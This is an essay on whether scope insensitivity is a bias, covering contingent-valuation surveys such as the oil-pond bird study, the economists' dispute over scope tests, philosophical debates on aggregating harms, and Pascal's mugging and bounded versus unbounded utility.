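# Is scope insensitivity a bias to correct or a legitimate feature of human values?

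## What the bird survey and later experiments show

Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, is the tendency to value a benefit or harm nearly the same regardless of how many people or animals it affects. Economists and psychologists have argued about it since the 1980s, mostly over surveys that ask the public what they would pay to protect birds, lakes or human lives. Effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time) took up the argument later, because much in ethics depends on whether a hundred times as many lives matter a hundred times as much. Many of them call scope insensitivity a bias and try to train themselves out of it. Their opponents reply that the surveys are poor evidence, that value can level off as numbers grow, or that harms to different people cannot be added together.

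Effective altruists often cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Scope Insensitivity* (2007), a short essay on the rationality forum LessWrong. It opens with a survey in which three groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. Yudkowsky adds that Toronto residents would pay little more to clean up every polluted lake in Ontario than to clean up those in one region, and that people in four western US states offered just 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas there than to protect one. He reports a similar pattern for human lives. When researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, willingness to pay rose only from $3.78 to $15.23. Yudkowsky concludes that an effective altruist has to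 reason about the numbers and not rely only on pity for the bird. His conclusion also depends on the view that every life counts equally, which no survey can establish.

The dollar amounts are willingness to pay, the most money a person says they would give up for a good. The survival of wild ducks has no market price, so economists estimate its value by contingent valuation. They describe the good in a survey and ask people what they would pay for it.

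What the three groups should have answered depends on how value grows with the number of birds. Value is linear if each further bird adds as much as the one before, concave if each adds less, and bounded if the total approaches a ceiling that no number of birds can pass. The table shows one example of each, assuming a value of $80 for 2,000 birds.

| Birds saved | Linear | Concave (square root) | Bounded (ceiling of $90) | Average answer |
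|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $800 | $253 | $89 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $8,000 | $800 | $90 | $88 |

The bounded column fits the answers rather well, so flat answers do not by themselves prove a mistake. The column's formula is $90 × n/(n + 250), where n is the number of birds, so the value stays below $90 and reaches half of that at 250 birds. But anyone who reads the answers as a considered view about birds has to accept a ceiling that low and a value that levels off that early.

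### Two shopping malls in Georgia

Exxon paid for the bird survey after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The company expected the government to claim damages on behalf of Americans who would never visit the area but still cared about it. Economists call the value these people place on it nonuse value. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to find out whether contingent valuation could measure it.

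*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey of 1,205 adults. In May and June 1991, recruiters stopped them at two malls in the Atlanta area, far from the birds in question, to fill in a questionnaire that took ten to twelve minutes. They read that migratory waterfowl were dying in waste-oil ponds along the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of the country, and that new regulations could make owners cover the ponds with wire netting. They then answered an open-ended question about the most their household would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, to prevent about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths. Each person saw only one of the three numbers.

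The team discarded 350 answers: 206 contained no figure, 95 were zeros that the team read as protests (for instance, that the oil companies should pay), 18 were implausibly large, nearly all of them more than a quarter of the person's income, and 31 were statistical outliers. That left 288, 286 and 281 usable answers for the three numbers of birds. The averages were the $80, $78 and $88 that Yudkowsky quotes, and the median was $25 in every group. The team found no difference between the three sets of answers in statistical tests.

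The answers varied widely, from nothing to $1,550. Based on the spread that the team reports, a rough 95% interval for the gap between the largest and smallest groups runs from minus $21 to plus $37. The noise could therefore have hidden a moderate rise, but not one close to tenfold.

Respondents also learned what share of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl was at stake: "much less than 1%" for 2,000 birds, "less than 1%" for 20,000 and "about 2%" for 200,000. This wording complicates the result because it makes the shares sound similar, when they are roughly 0.02%, 0.2% and 2%, a hundredfold range.

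Exxon's part in the work is also somewhat unclear. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes in the foreword to the 2010 edition that they chose their topics without pressure or guidance from the company. William Desvousges, in the preface to the same edition, recalls that the proposal was written in response to a list of research ideas from Exxon, and thanks Exxon staff for guidance on all aspects of the research. He also says the result surprised him, since he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

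### The economists' dispute

The leading defender of contingent valuation has been Richard Carson of the University of California, San Diego, who had a stake of his own because he ran the economic side of the government's damage assessment for the Exxon Valdez. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) concedes that surveys can produce answers that don't vary with the amount of the good, but denies that they must. His evidence comes from scope tests, which check whether people told about a larger amount of a good state a higher willingness to pay than people told about a smaller amount. He lists over 30 studies that tested the two amounts on separate samples and found a significant difference, and only a handful that clearly did not.

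Carson also reexamined the famous examples. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had published a graph of the Ontario lakes results but no statistical test, and Carson read from the graph that people would pay about 50% more for all the lakes than for the one region. In another Exxon-sponsored study, the average was $28.54 for one large wilderness area and $78.90 for all 57, a much larger increase than the 28% in Yudkowsky's essay. The bird survey is better evidence of insensitivity. When Carson trimmed the most extreme 10% of answers, he found a significant upward slope, but his fitted line rises only from $48 for 2,000 birds to about $64 for 200,000. He concludes that the survey should probably count as a case of insensitivity, though he considers quick interviews in shopping malls a poor method.

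Fifteen years later, Carson (2012) was less forgiving. He argues in *Contingent Valuation* that the percentages explain why the answers differed so little, and that many professional ecologists would have answered the same way. An ecologist who cares about the population has little reason to distinguish a loss of 0.02% from one of 0.2%. Carson reports that Michael Hanemann repeated the survey in 2008, again in a shopping mall, with 1% of the birds at risk in one version and 10% in the other, and found a sizeable and significant difference between the answers. This is good evidence that the wording mattered, but it helps less with the question of bias, because a person who cares about each drowning bird should not need the percentage.

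Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two tests, one of whether people pay more for a larger benefit and the other of whether they pay enough more. A statistically significant difference shows only the first. Carson's list of successes includes a survey of drinking-water risks that he ran with Robert Mitchell, which is very probably the one Yudkowsky cites as a failure. Both men can be right, because a fourfold rise in payment is easy to detect but small beside a 600-fold rise in risk.

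After the spill, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge the method. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) quotes the panel as listing "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" among the faults that would make a survey unreliable. The panel later explained that it meant implausibly unresponsive answers, whatever their statistical significance, but it gave no number for how responsive answers should be.

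Economists have disagreed about that missing number ever since. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, found only three studies in which anyone could judge whether the response was an appropriate size. They favour an adding-up test, which requires that what people would pay for A, plus what they would pay for B once they have A, equal what they would pay for both. Carson objects that students fail this test with coffee and pizza.

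Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, continues the defense of Carson's side. He reports his opponents' finding that little more than a third of scope studies pass outright, but disputes how they sort the studies. He also complains that BP funded them to discredit the method after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, on which he had advised the State of Florida. He says one of his own papers counts as a pass because the published version left out extra analyses showing where the effect disappeared, which a referee had dismissed as "nonsense". If that happens often, the published record makes the method look better than it is.

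Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, reran 52 comparisons between separate samples, not all of them necessarily about scope. They found that the choice of estimation method can also determine whether a difference is statistically significant. Their abstract and introduction differ on which methods detect more differences.

### How much should the answer rise?

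A better measure than pass or fail is scope elasticity, the percentage rise in willingness to pay for each one percent rise in the amount of the good. For large changes one can divide the logarithm of the ratio of payments by the logarithm of the ratio of amounts. The birds give

ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02

and the drinking-water survey gives

ln(15.23/3.78) / ln(2.43/0.004) = 1.394 / 6.409 ≈ 0.22.

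An elasticity of 1 corresponds to linear value, and 0.5 to the square-root column in the table above. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, report that some economists accept any elasticity reliably above zero as adequate, while others have proposed thresholds of 0.2 or 0.5. The average for 200,000 birds would have had to be about $201 to reach 0.2 and $800 to reach 0.5. The bird survey result meets none of these standards, and the drinking water result barely exceeds 0.2.

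These verdicts can depend on how elasticity is calculated. Lopes and Kipperberg use a different formula, which measures changes relative to the midpoint between the two values and gives about 0.05 for the birds and 0.60 for the drinking water. The birds still fail, but the drinking water now passes both thresholds even though the survey answers are the same.

In their own survey, Lopes and Kipperberg asked 1,400 Norwegians whether they would pay a higher annual tax to prevent an oil spill off the Lofoten islands. Each person read about one of four spills. Estimated willingness to pay rose steadily from 1,086 kroner a year for the smallest spill to 1,869 for the largest, but only these two extremes differed significantly. The elasticity between them was 0.27, and the average over all pairs of spills was 0.18. When Lopes and Kipperberg allowed for how likely each person thought such a spill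 was, the two figures rose to 0.41 and 0.30. With a different estimation method, they fell to 0.08 and 0.06. Chung (2025) obtained elasticities of 0.588 from people who saw a remote ecosystem in virtual reality and 0.576 from people who watched a video. Careful presentation can therefore raise the response to scope well above that in the bird survey, though it remains less than proportional.

Willingness to pay depends on a household's budget as well as on how much it values birds. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that somebody who would spend $100 to save ten swans cannot spend $1,000,000 to save 100,000, even if they think the swans are worth it. This is a sound objection to expecting proportional answers, like those in the linear column, since few households could pay $8,000 a year for waterfowl. But budgets do not explain the survey result, because the typical respondent offered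 $25 and could have offered $63, the amount implied by an elasticity of 0.2, without going short.

### Why the answers stay flat

Psychologists have offered several explanations, which differ on what, if anything, has gone wrong. Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade proposed that people picture a single exhausted, oil-soaked bird. Their feelings about that image determine most of what they offer to pay, and the number of birds adds only a little. If so, the answer is a poor guide to what people value, because it measures a reaction to one bird when the question was about thousands. They might well reject their own answer on reflection.

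Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested instead that people are buying moral satisfaction. They pay until they feel they have done their part, and how much that takes depends on their character and their bank balance. On this account, people honestly report what that satisfaction is worth to them, and anyone who reads the amount as the value of the birds is mistaken. Many economists think the distinction is unimportant. Carson argues that if people really would pay, their motives are their own business. That may be enough for a court that has to set damages, but not for someone who wants to know how much the birds matter.

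Another explanation is that people go numb to large numbers. Human senses register proportions, so an extra candle is easier to notice in a dark room than in a bright one, and perhaps the sense of tragedy works the same way. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested this in 1997. Yudkowsky recounts that they described health programmes that would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees. Support was far higher when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. People also wanted a cure to save many more lives before they would fund it when the disease killed 290,000 people a year than when it killed 15,000.

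The camp result is harder for defenders of flat answers to explain than the bird survey. The number of lives saved is the same in both camps, so support should be equal whether the value of saving lives is linear, concave or bounded. People responded to the share of the camp saved, 41% against 2%. Defenders could say that rescuing nearly half of a community is a distinct good, or that help is more likely to work in a small camp. Either may be true, but both are different from the claim that the value of saving lives levels off as the number grows.

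### When people see the options side by side

In nearly all of these surveys, each person saw only one number. Psychologists call this separate evaluation, as opposed to joint evaluation, in which the same person compares several options. The difference matters for the charge of bias because a respondent who sees only the figure of 20,000 birds has no way to tell whether that is many or few. If the same respondent would give a higher figure after seeing all three numbers, then the flat averages reflect a missing comparison more than a settled view about birds. Boyle similarly argues in his foreword to the work of Desvousges and colleagues that separate surveys require a rigour that shoppers don't need, because shoppers see the alternatives side by side on the shelf.

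Joint evaluation does change the answers. Carson writes that when one person values several amounts of a good, researchers almost always find that the amount matters. Kahneman thought such results proved little, since people who see a larger and a smaller amount will price the larger one higher just to look consistent. Carson's counterexample is a survey in which people valued three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California. They valued the second more than the first, but the third much less than either, because it would have toppled many of the mineral towers the lake is famous for. People who were merely pricing more water higher would not have valued the third rise so little.

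People can respond to the amount of a good without responding in proportion to it. Carson notes that when people value several levels of a good, the value of each further step tends to decline, often to zero. Ståle Navrud and colleagues had asked Norwegians about the same four Lofoten spills, showing each person all four. Their estimates were almost identical to the ones Lopes and Kipperberg got by showing each person a single spill. The two surveys used different forms of payment, so the match may be partly luck. But on those figures, people who saw all four spills would still pay less than twice as much to prevent the worst as to prevent the smallest.

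## Does each further life matter as much as the last?

Whether the Norwegians should have offered still more to prevent the worst spill depends on how much each further unit of a good is worth. Yudkowsky says the thousandth life matters exactly as much as the first.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In *One Life Against the World* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that turning one stranger's life around felt as good as a major scientific insight, and guesses that saving the whole world would feel no better. If so, we can't use the feeling to judge the difference between the two. He then imagines two deaf children asleep on a railway track. A bystander drags one clear, then stops to sip a Diet Pepsi as the train approaches the other, reasoning that one life already has unimaginable value. The excuse is absurd because saving the first child doesn't reduce what the second stands to lose.

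In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the value of saving a life does not depend on how many other lives there are, so the value of saving three lives is three times the value of saving one. The inference is valid. If each further life adds the same value c, however many people are already safe, then saving n lives is worth c × n, and value is linear in the number of lives saved. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that the value of saving a life does depend on how many others are safe.

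Yudkowsky cites an Israeli experiment in which people gave far more to treat one sick child than to treat a group of eight, though the sum needed was the same. If those donations reflected a considered judgement, they would imply that the other seven recoveries make the outcome worse. He thinks it more likely that the brain fails to multiply.

The same essay contains a weaker argument. Someone who splits $100 among five efforts that each save 5,000 lives rescues 25,000 people, when a single $100 effort could have rescued 50,000. This is a good reason not to trust one's feelings about the five efforts. But the argument assumes only that saving 50,000 lives is better than saving 25,000, which is also true if value is concave or bounded, as long as it keeps rising. Strict proportionality depends on the claim that each life's value is independent of the others.

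### Is it an error at all?

One reader of Yudkowsky's essays objected that calling flat answers a "brain error" assumes Yudkowsky's view of value. Respondents may care about birds but also about their rent, sick people, or looking decent to the interviewer. If they weigh these things differently from Yudkowsky, their brains need not be faulty.

Questions of fact can test this, because nobody's values affect the right answer. *Superforecasting* describes a study that asked some people how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and others how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters answered 40% and 41%, while people with outstanding forecasting records answered 15% and 24%. The ordinary forecasters' answers make sense only if the regime had almost no chance of falling in the second three months. So people do overlook scope even where tastes and budgets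 are irrelevant, which makes it more likely that they overlook it with birds too. The study doesn't show how much an answer about birds should rise with the number of birds.

Another reply is that people should be judged by their own goals. Someone who wants to save money but spends hours avoiding a $5 expense, when the same effort would have avoided a $500 one, has failed by their own standard. By this test, scope insensitivity is a bias only in people who already believe that each life or each bird counts equally. Many people believe this about human lives, but far fewer have a settled view about birds. A defender of flat answers therefore needs a coherent view of value that justifies them.

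### Value that levels off

The obvious candidate is concave value. A tenth coat is worth less than a first, and perhaps the same goes for birds. Suppose that 10 million waterfowl use the flyway, so that 200,000 are 2% of them, and that the value of the flock is the natural logarithm of its size. Preventing k deaths is then worth

ln(10,000,000) − ln(10,000,000 − k).

| Deaths prevented | Value | Compared with 2,000 |
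|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.00020 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 0.00200 | 10 |
| 200,000 | 0.02020 | 101 |

If value rises with the logarithm of flock size, saving 200,000 birds from a flock of 10 million is worth slightly more than a hundred times as much as saving 2,000, because birds become scarcer with each death. Any concave curve gives a ratio of more than a hundred if losses are measured from the full flock, however sharply the curve bends. Starting from 9.8 million and adding birds back gives a logarithmic ratio of 99. A logarithmic curve bends little over a change of 2%, and most charities change the number of people in the world by far less than that. A concave relation between value and the number alive therefore does not explain why people's answers barely change with the number saved.

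Someone who cares only about whether the species survives should offer close to nothing for either number of birds, not $80 for each, because losing 2% of the flock hardly threatens the species.

The value of saving a life might instead fall as the same person saves more of them. Suppose a donor's good deeds are worth the square root of the number of birds that donor saves. Saving 200,000 birds is then worth only ten times as much as saving 2,000, and a curve that levels off faster would make the difference smaller still. But the value now depends on who does the saving. A hundred donors who save 2,000 birds each achieve ten times as much as one donor who saves 200,000, although the same number of birds survive. On this view, a surgeon who has performed a thousand successful operations has less reason than a beginner to save the next patient. Someone can care about their own record in this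 way, but that is different from caring about birds or patients.

It also does not seem to drive most flat answers. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments. The results were generally inconsistent with the idea that people treat the question as a request for a contribution, pay for the warm glow of taking part, or keep a fixed budget for such goods.

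A limit on what each person owes is easier to defend. A household might decide that $80 a year is its fair share for wildlife, whatever the number of ducks, and still agree that 200,000 deaths are a hundred times as bad as 2,000. Yudkowsky rejects any such limit, and writes that whoever knowingly saves one life when they could have saved two is as guilty as a murderer. That doesn't follow from his arithmetic, because lives can add up without everyone being obliged to save as many as possible. But even a household that caps its giving at $80 has good reason to want the money spent where it saves the most birds.

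### Diminishing returns on utility itself

There is some evidence that people apply diminishing returns where they don't belong. In two studies by Greene and Baron (2001), *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, people judged how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were. As one would expect, they gave less weight to gains at the high end of the scale. They also rated the utility of each outcome, meaning how good it was for the person receiving it, and judged distributions described by these ratings instead of by dollars or years.

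If a person rates incomes of $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000 at 40, 60 and 80 points, the ratings already allow for the fact that an extra dollar matters less to the rich. By their own account, then, going from 40 to 60 points is as large a benefit as going from 60 to 80. The participants still discounted the higher step again, about as steeply as they had discounted money and years. One experiment found a similar pattern with gambles. Greene and Baron conclude that people apply a reasonable rule of thumb too broadly.

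This conclusion is open to dispute. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, so they would discount the higher step on purpose. The studies also concern how much individuals have, and applying them to how many individuals there are requires a further inference. Still, they make it plausible that someone who thinks each further life matters less than the last is carrying over a habit learned from money.

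### Torture and dust specks

If each harm counts in full no matter how many others there are, enough small harms must outweigh any large one. In *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007), Yudkowsky asked readers whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, all of them 3s, about 7.6 trillion levels high. Yudkowsky later explained that he had picked a number "large enough to make math unnecessary". He ruled out side effects such as car crashes. He withheld his own answer at first, but his position is that the specks are worse.

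The usual argument for his answer goes by small steps. Torturing one person for fifty years seems less bad than torturing a thousand people for fifty years minus one second. That in turn seems less bad than torturing a million people for fifty years minus two seconds. Fifty years contain about 1.6 billion seconds, so the chain eventually reaches a moment of pain for a number of people that has about 4.7 billion digits. A few more steps reduce the pain to a speck of dust. The number of people is then still far smaller than even a tower of four 3s, which has 3.6 trillion digits.

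Anyone who prefers the specks has to reject some part of the chain argument. They could hold that there is one particular second at which no number of people tortured for slightly less time would be worse. Or they could deny that "worse than" carries over from one end of the chain to the other, a possibility the philosopher Larry Temkin takes seriously. Both options are hard to believe, but many people find it even harder to believe that the torture is the better outcome.

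The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends Yudkowsky's verdict in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*. A commenter replied that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are a trillion isolated events, which no one experiences together. This is an objection to aggregation itself, the adding up of harms to different people.

### Refusing to add

John Taurek gave the classic statement of that refusal in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Someone has a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance, because each of the five stands to lose only their own life and nobody stands to lose five. He would save five valuable objects from a fire before one, but he thinks objects matter for what they are worth to someone, while people matter because of what each of them stands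 to lose.

Derek Parfit answered in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that equal concern is why numbers matter: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." His argument requires only that there is more suffering when five people suffer than when one does, not that anyone feels all five people's pain. *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* similarly argues that people who oppose adding up different people's good fail to want each person's good separately. Someone who did would have five reasons to help the five and one reason to help the one.

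Parfit later argued that a policy of never adding small benefits together can leave everyone worse off. Richard Chappell's blog post *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes the case. A community of a million people can either give one person another year of life, about half a million minutes, or give everyone else one more minute. The single year looks more important. But if the community faces this choice a million times and always gives the year, each time to a different person, everyone gains one year. Everyone would have gained nearly two years if it had always chosen the extra minutes.

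That is a strong case against a standing policy of refusing to add up small effects. It is a weaker case against refusing in a single choice, because the minutes become valuable by accumulating within one life, and dust specks spread over 3^^^3 people don't accumulate in anyone's life.

Few later philosophers have fully accepted Taurek's view. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match, which has an hour left, for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many millions are watching. But he also thinks we should save two people from death rather than one, because otherwise the second of the two could complain that we treated the case as if she were not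 there.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, offers a rule that gives both verdicts. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it, and one should choose the side whose counting claims have the largest total. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of mild headaches can.

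Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, argues that a claim counts against a stranger's life only if the person who has it could permissibly put it first. On this view, people may use their own resources to prevent their own paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, but they may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Many people seem to share these judgements. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and academics, 64% would let enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death but no number of headaches. Another 4% would let both outweigh it, and 31% would let neither. Voorhoeve notes that people interested in the topic were probably overrepresented.

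### Horton's objection

The main objection to partial views like this comes from Horton (2018) in *Always Aggregate*. Hart (2024) restates it with hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Hart supposes that five lost limbs outweigh a death, that a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia, and that a lost finger is too minor to count against a death.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Treat |
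|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | A: 1 death | B: 5 lost limbs | B |
| Separate | C: 100 paraplegias | D: 1,000 lost fingers | D |
| Merged wards | A and C | B and D | ? |

It seems that B and D should win again when the wards merge. But between the death in A and the thousand fingers in D, the death wins because the fingers don't count. Merging the wards adds the hundred paraplegias to the death's side and the five lost limbs to the fingers' side. If B and D then win, the death's side goes from winning to losing even though it gained more claims, and graver ones, than the other side. Hart agrees with Horton that no acceptable view can allow this. The alternative is to treat A and C, but then two wards that lost separately beat two that won.

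Hart argues that this second result is tolerable. A football team with the better player in every position can still lose to a side that plays well together, and merging the wards similarly changes which claims compete with each other. He proposes matching each claim with the relevant opposing claim closest to it in strength. The paraplegias then cancel the lost limbs, nothing left in B and D can outweigh the death, and A and C win. The rule also gives the patients who lose out a better explanation, since it is easier to tell someone that she will lose a limb because others faced paraplegia than because others faced losing a finger.

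Horton anticipated a reply of this kind. He imagines a rescuer with one pair of buttons for A and B and another pair for C and D. If the rescuer's arms are too short to press a button in each pair at once, the choices seem separate, and the rescuer should choose B and D. If the rescuer's arms were slightly longer, choosing A and C would be permissible. Hart answers that arm span is irrelevant because the choices are separate as long as neither restricts the other, even if the rescuer makes them at the same moment.

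This deals with the example, but it makes the right choice depend on options the rescuer would never take. A rescuer with two free choices ends up treating B and D, although A and C were also available. If the mixed options (A with D, and B with C) are removed, the right choice becomes A and C. Voorhoeve defends his own view against a similar objection, that priorities should not depend on what other options are available. Readers who cannot accept such dependence have a good reason to add up all harms, as Horton recommends.

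Risk causes further trouble for partial views. It seems right to save one person from a sure migraine rather than another from a one-in-a-billion risk of death. But a billion such choices would prevent a billion migraines and, in expectation, allow one death, a trade that partial views forbid. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses risk to argue that no partial view can be adequate. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the real conflict is with certain principles about choices made over time, which there are independent reasons to reject.

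### Back to the ducks

All of Horton's puzzles depend on harms that differ in severity. The bird survey varies only the number of ducks that drown, so a person can choose the dust specks over the torture, side with Hart against Horton, and still think 200,000 deaths are far worse than 2,000.

If Taurek's view extended to animals, it could excuse the flat answers of people who care about what each duck stands to lose. They would weigh the cost to their household against one duck at a time, so they would pay no more to save 200,000 ducks than to save one. But $80 would then have to be a reasonable price for saving a single duck. They would also have to toss a coin if they could cover only one of two ponds, one with 2,000 ducks and the other with 200,000. Taurek's view would not excuse the flat answers of people who value waterfowl as part of the landscape, because he lets numbers count for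 objects.

Scanlon would let numbers decide between the ponds if ducks had claims like ours, and Voorhoeve would give the larger loss a hundred times as much weight. But Voorhoeve's rule allows one defense of a flat payment. If a duck's death is serious enough to weigh against a household's loss of $80 but not against a loss of $800, the household would never be required to pay $800, however many ducks were at stake, and its payment could stop rising at a few thousand. Even so, if its $80 could protect only one of the ponds, the household should choose the one with 200,000 ducks.

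## Should tiny chances of enormous value decide what we do?

The household choosing between two ponds knows that its $80 will work. Most donors can't be so sure. The usual way to compare uncertain options is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. A 5% chance of saving 200,000 ducks has an expected value of 10,000 ducks. If value is linear, that beats saving 2,000 for certain.

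Maximizing expected value causes trouble when prizes can grow without limit. Suppose a sure good is worth v and a gamble pays off with probability p. The gamble has the higher expected value if its prize is worth more than v/p. If value increases linearly with the number of lives saved, some prize is always large enough, however small p is. So anyone who maximizes expected value and counts every life equally must accept fanaticism, the view that some tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any given modest good for certain.

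### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people, a number far larger than the 3^^^3 in the dust specks example. Under a standard formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable only as its shortest description gets longer. Because "3^^^^3" is very short, the probability of the threat shrinks far more slowly than the number of victims grows, so the lower probability of a bigger threat doesn't offset its size. Yudkowsky would still refuse to pay, though he can't say which principle justifies refusing. He worries that an AI built to weigh outcomes by these probabilities would pay.

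In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun and asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep this promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected value of the offer is therefore 100 happy days, against the one he would give up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

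Pascal gave a better answer earlier in the dialogue, when he put the chance that the mugger would return ten times the money at 1 in 1,000, but the chance of 2,000 times as much far lower. If his probability for a promise of N days always stayed below 1 in N, every promise would be worth less than a day to him. His mistake, if it is one, is giving the same probability to every promise the mugger might make.

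It is hard to say why probabilities should fall that fast. One suggestion is a "leverage penalty", which treats it as extremely unlikely that any one person's choice affects so many others. An opponent answers that if 3^^^3 people can exist at all, then 3^^^3 people might be making the same ordinary decision in parallel, and even the choice of a sandwich would have enormous stakes. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel. But they would have to cancel almost perfectly, because if people keep their word even slightly more often than chance, the remainder multiplied by 3^^^^3 is still vast.

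### The case for a ceiling

A ceiling on value stops the mugger from winning by promising more days, even if larger promises are no less probable. If no number of extra days can be worth more than 10 billion times one day, a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of them is worth at most a millionth of a day. Concave value without a ceiling doesn't prevent this. If value rises with the square root of the number of days, the mugger can make the same chance worth more than one day by promising more than 10^32 days.

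Another argument for a ceiling comes from the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than any finite prize, including every prize it can pay. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how odd this is using two independent St Petersburg gambles. Whatever the second pays, its owner would swap the winnings for a ticket to the first, even though the first gamble is no better than the second.

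One might blame the expected value rule for this. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano shows in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) that the problem goes deeper. Write A < B for "B is better than A", where A and B are lotteries over outcomes. His theorem says that no such ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Antisymmetry: A < B and B < A are never both true.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an outcome X0 and an endless sequence X1, X2, X4, X8, … such that X0 is worse than an even chance of X0 or X1, and each member of the sequence is worse than an even chance of X0 or the next member.
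- Dominance: if Ai < Bi for every i, then a lottery that yields each Ai with probability pi is worse than one that yields each Bi with the same probability.

The proof takes a few lines. Consider the lottery

L = 1/2 X0 + 1/4 X1 + 1/8 X2 + 1/16 X4 + …

If we split up the chance of X0, we can write the same lottery as

L = 1/2 (1/2 X0 + 1/2 X1) + 1/4 (1/2 X0 + 1/2 X2) + 1/8 (1/2 X0 + 1/2 X4) + …

The condition of unbounded utilities implies that each bracket in the second line is better than the matching outcome in the first. Dominance then implies that L is better than L, which contradicts Antisymmetry.

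Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utilities. People who drop Dominance instead may have to say that if their prospects are already infinitely good, an extra dollar in every possible world would be no improvement. Several readers objected that the proof needs lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. They argued that someone could value lives without limit, provided that very large numbers of lives are unlikely enough. Christiano answered that his own beliefs about how many happy people there might be already behave like the St Petersburg gamble.

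*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025), a post on LessWrong, discusses a related proof by the philosopher Vann McGee. Under certain assumptions, people with unbounded utilities will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. The post presents the proof as compelling but not the only consideration. An older LessWrong comment replies to McGee that "the utility function is not up for grabs", meaning that someone who loves life without limit can't stop just because it leads them to accept bad bets. I think that is too quick, since people do revise their values when those values conflict with their other beliefs. But the theorems show only that we must give up at least one of their assumptions, and putting a ceiling on utility has its own problems.

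### The case against a ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
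| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone who values years linearly accepts all 50,000 and almost certainly dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The alternative, which they call timidity, is to refuse some trade and so pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny loss of probability. The only other option is to deny transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

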